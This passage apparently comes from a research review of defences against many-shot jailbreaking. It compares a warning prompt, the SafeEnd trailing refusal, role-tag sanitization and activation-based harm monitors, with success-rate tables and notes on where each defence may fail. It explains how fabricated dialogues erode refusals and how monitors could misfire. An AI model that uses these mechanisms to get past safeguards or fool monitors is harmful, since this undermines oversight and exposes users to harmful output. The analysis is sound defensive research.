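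The refusals seemed simply to offset some of the harmful examples. Claude 2.0's average compliance rate rose from 46% at 128 shots to 59% at 205, so a drop of 7 points is roughly what would result from using 160 shots instead of 205. By that rough estimate, each refusal cancelled about two harmful dialogues. A defender could add more refusals to match a longer attack, but the researchers thought this impractical.

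The researchers began the warning by telling Claude that the coming question might try to trick it into going against its values, and that it was free to refuse. They added that the question might be harmless, so Claude should weigh the intent carefully. They ended by reminding Claude to reply only if this didn't conflict with its principles. Neither the opening paragraph nor the closing line named a type of harm or mentioned the dialogues.

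The warning may have worked better than the refusals because its last line came just before the answer, while the refusals were more than 200 dialogues away. It may also have worked better because it was an explicit instruction, while Claude had to infer what the refusals meant. Or asking Claude to weigh the intent of the question may have prompted a judgment of harm that it had stopped making.

Splitting the warning in two would help separate these explanations. If the opening paragraph worked by itself, the instruction would matter more than its position. If an unrelated sentence at the end also worked, interrupting the pattern would be enough. Researchers could test for renewed harm recognition by measuring the harm signal at the target request with and without the opening paragraph.

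Anthropic reported none of these tests and left the effect on ordinary use to future work. The 2% could therefore mean that Claude recognized the harmful requests again, or that it started refusing nearly everything, including harmless questions.

### One refusal after the target request

Chen and colleagues moved the refusal example to the end of the prompt, after the target request. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant apologizes and declines. They used the same exchange for every model and attack.

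The example's position is odd because a prompt normally ends with the request the model should answer, but this one ends with a different request that has already been answered. A useful reply has to return to the earlier request. Chen and colleagues specify the order of the text but not the role tags, so the example could be a separate pair of turns or part of the user's final message. If it is a separate pair, the model might say more about the example's security question instead. A judge would score that reply as safe even though the model never refused the target request.

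Tests on harmless tasks suggest that models don't often ignore the question and reply to the refusal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it. It could not have scored this well with SafeEnd if it regularly ignored the problems. None of the four main models lost more than 0.7 points on any of seven benchmarks.

The table gives success rates for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench and AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

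| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The paper labels these as 32-shot results, but its discussion of longer prompts says Llama reached its highest rate, 63.5%, only at 64 shots, so the table may show each model's highest rate. The effect of the defence is clear either way, since with it, success against both models stayed at about 4% or less at every length up to 256 shots. GPT-4o and Gemini improved less because they already resisted about 90% of the attacks.

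#### Why the position matters

The researchers also tried the older defence on Llama, with ten refusals in the prompt. On HarmBench, this reduced the attack's success rate only from 63.5% to 55.0%, much like the result for Claude 2.0. They then tested the single SafeEnd example in different positions. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful dialogues and 4.2% with it at the end.

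The wording was the same each time, so position must explain most of the difference. One example in the right place, with no explicit instruction, worked about as well for Llama as the warning did for Claude. The refusals in Anthropic's experiment probably failed largely because they came first. This agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that harmful examples also have the most influence just before the target request.

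A safety example at the end of the prompt is closest to the answer, and it is also the only one that comes after the target request. Either difference could explain its effect. Placing the example between the last harmful dialogue and the target request would help separate these explanations. If SafeEnd worked nearly as well there, being close to the answer would be enough to explain its effect. If it didn't, the model might be applying the example's refusal to the unanswered request that comes just before it in the end position.

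#### Whether SafeEnd is selective

SafeEnd hardly changed how often the models refused harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% in Qwen. On OKTest, a similar set of everyday questions, they rose from 8.0% to 8.4% in Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% in Qwen. By comparison, a training-based defence called MUSE raised Llama's refusals on XSTest to 28.0%.

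One refusal about computer security restored refusals to many other kinds of harmful request, with little effect on harmless ones. That refusal contains no general definition of harm, so most of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones must have come from the model.

This evidence is stronger because SafeEnd comes after the target request. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so a harm score at the request's last token would be exactly the same with and without SafeEnd. The theory behind SafeEnd describes a corrective shift at the target request, but any correction has to happen at later tokens. The model therefore refused using activations that the harmful dialogues had already affected, and those activations still contained enough information to support a refusal.

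That does not yet show that the model had recognized the harm before it read the example. The activations in the earliest layers contain little more than the words of the request, and the model could have used them to judge the request from scratch at the later tokens. The tests on harmless requests also didn't place any harmful dialogues before the request, so they don't rule out that Llama might refuse even a question about cooking after 64 harmful dialogues and a refusal.

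The results on other attacks give some reason to check for this. Crescendo and X-teaming both build up to a harmful request over several turns. With SafeEnd, their success rate was 0.0% in all 16 combinations of attack, model and benchmark, including one where it had been 100%. This could be a real success, but a model would also score 0.0% if it refused everything in such conversations or kept replying to the security question. Reading the answers, or ending the same conversations with a harmless request, would show which explanation is right.

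SafeEnd added only about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query on Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for the ten refusals. The prompts were fairly short, though. Those for GPT-4o averaged 2,649 tokens with the defence included, while Anthropic's longest ran to nearly 70,000, and one example may not be enough at that length.

### Removing the assistant's voice

With input sanitization, the company hosting the model deletes real role tags from the text a user sends, so the user can't insert fabricated assistant turns. An attacker can still write the dialogues with invented tags, but the model receives them all inside one user message.

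Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training. The table shows the share of replies that their two judges rated appropriate at 48 shots, or at 28 shots for the third source.

| Test set | Real role tags | Invented role tags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first source | 54–56% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78–79% | 100% |
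| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% |

With invented tags, the attack almost stopped working on harmful questions, even though the model still read dozens of harmful requests with helpful answers. This suggests that reading such exchanges isn't enough to make the requests seem acceptable, and that the examples work mainly when the model takes the fabricated replies to be its own. The result fits the account in which the examples change the assistant's character, but it also fits a simpler one in which the model continues its own apparent habit of not refusing.

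Ackerman and Panickssery suggest another explanation, that a small model like Llama-3.1-8B can't always interpret unfamiliar tags. This can be at most part of the reason, because the model must have interpreted the invented tags well enough to learn from the dialogues. With those tags, it was still rude in 54% to 73% of its replies, depending on the judge, and the negative log-likelihood of the insults fell at the same rate as with real tags.

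Sanitization probably did less against the insults because eliciting them only requires overcoming the model's politeness, not a trained refusal, so even a slightly weaker pattern is often enough. If so, the real assistant tag adds to the influence of the examples but isn't essential to it.

Ackerman and Panickssery's result is closer to Anthropic's than they suggest. They present the two as opposites because changed tags did nothing to protect Claude 2.0, but Anthropic tested changed tags only on insults, where the slope stayed about the same in both Claude and Llama. The results differ in the starting point, since changed tags made insults slightly more likely in Claude and less likely in Llama. There is no comparable result for Claude on harmful requests, where sanitization helped Llama most.

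Larger models may well be better at working out who is speaking, in which case sanitization would protect them less. Researchers could test separately whether it matters who gives the harmful answers by keeping the real tags and having the assistant report what another named character said. The model could easily parse the conversation, but the harmful answers would no longer be its own. If the attack failed even in a large model, that would show that it matters whether the answers seem to come from the assistant.

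Sanitization also depends on someone controlling the input. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can leave the real tags in place.

### Monitors that read internal states

A monitor uses only information already in the model's activations. It adds nothing to the prompt, so it can't act as a reminder to the model. This makes monitors a good way to look for harm recognition during an attack, if researchers know which signal they are reading.

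#### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard from the harm score at the last instruction token, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as the reference groups. Latent Guard averages the score over all layers and flags a request if the average is above zero. It doesn't need a second model because the first already computes the activations as it reads the prompt.

The researchers tested it only on prompts the model had handled wrongly. The table gives the share each monitor classified correctly, with Latent Guard first and Llama Guard 3 second.

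| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful adversarial suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Successful persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Successful templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmful requests accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

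Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. It caught many harmful prompts that the model answered, so the activations often contain a usable sign of harm even when refusal fails. But its results varied a lot. It caught all the template attacks on the two Llama models but only about half of those on Qwen2. A good result on one attack therefore doesn't reliably predict the result on another, and the study didn't include many-shot prompts.

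Long prompts could also make the threshold unreliable. If 200 harmful dialogues raised every score by 0.1, Latent Guard would flag a harmless request that scores −0.05 by itself. Catching every many-shot attack would then not show that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Detecting a many-shot prompt is also different from recognizing harm in its target request. The first harmful request in the prompt has no dialogues before it, so the examples can't yet have changed how the model reads it. A monitor that checked every request should therefore be able to flag many of these prompts near the beginning, even if the model no longer recognized harm by the end. This would be a useful defence, but only the score at the final request is evidence of how the examples affect harm recognition.

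#### A detector built on attention heads

Yin and colleagues built their detector from the attention heads they had studied during attacks. It measures how far each head's output points along the refusal direction, compared with that head's usual output on harmless prompts. It uses only the heads that separate harmful from harmless requests well, averages the highest few scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The method requires no weight training, but the researchers use labelled examples to choose the threshold.

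They tested it on ten benchmarks and scored it by macro-F1. For a single class, such as "harmful", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful and $R$ is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for the harmless class, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The detector averaged 0.888 using Llama-3-8B's activations. The dedicated safety classifiers WildGuard and Qwen3Guard averaged 0.880 and 0.877, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.599. These averages give larger benchmarks more weight, and SALAD-Bench supplies about 10,000 of the 25,500 prompts. On a set of HarmBench requests with automated attacks added, WildGuard scored 0.922 and the detector scored 0.891. The paper calls its results "competitive", which seems right.

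Comparing the detector with the model's own refusals is more useful for studying harm recognition. If a refusal counts as a verdict of "harmful", Qwen-7B averages 0.506, while the detector scores 0.860 using the same model's activations. Qwen-7B evidently has information about these prompts that its refusals don't reflect. The gap was smaller in Llama-2-7B, where refusals scored 0.664 and the detector 0.752. On the HarmBench attacks, the detector scored 0.797, lower than the 0.832 for Llama-2's own refusals.

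None of the ten benchmarks has a separate score for many-shot prompts. Even a high score on such prompts would be hard to interpret, because the detector, like the head scores behind it, measures the refusal direction, and the harmful example dialogues could trigger it. Latent Guard is better suited to testing whether the model recognizes the final request as harmful, because it measures a separate harm signal at that request.
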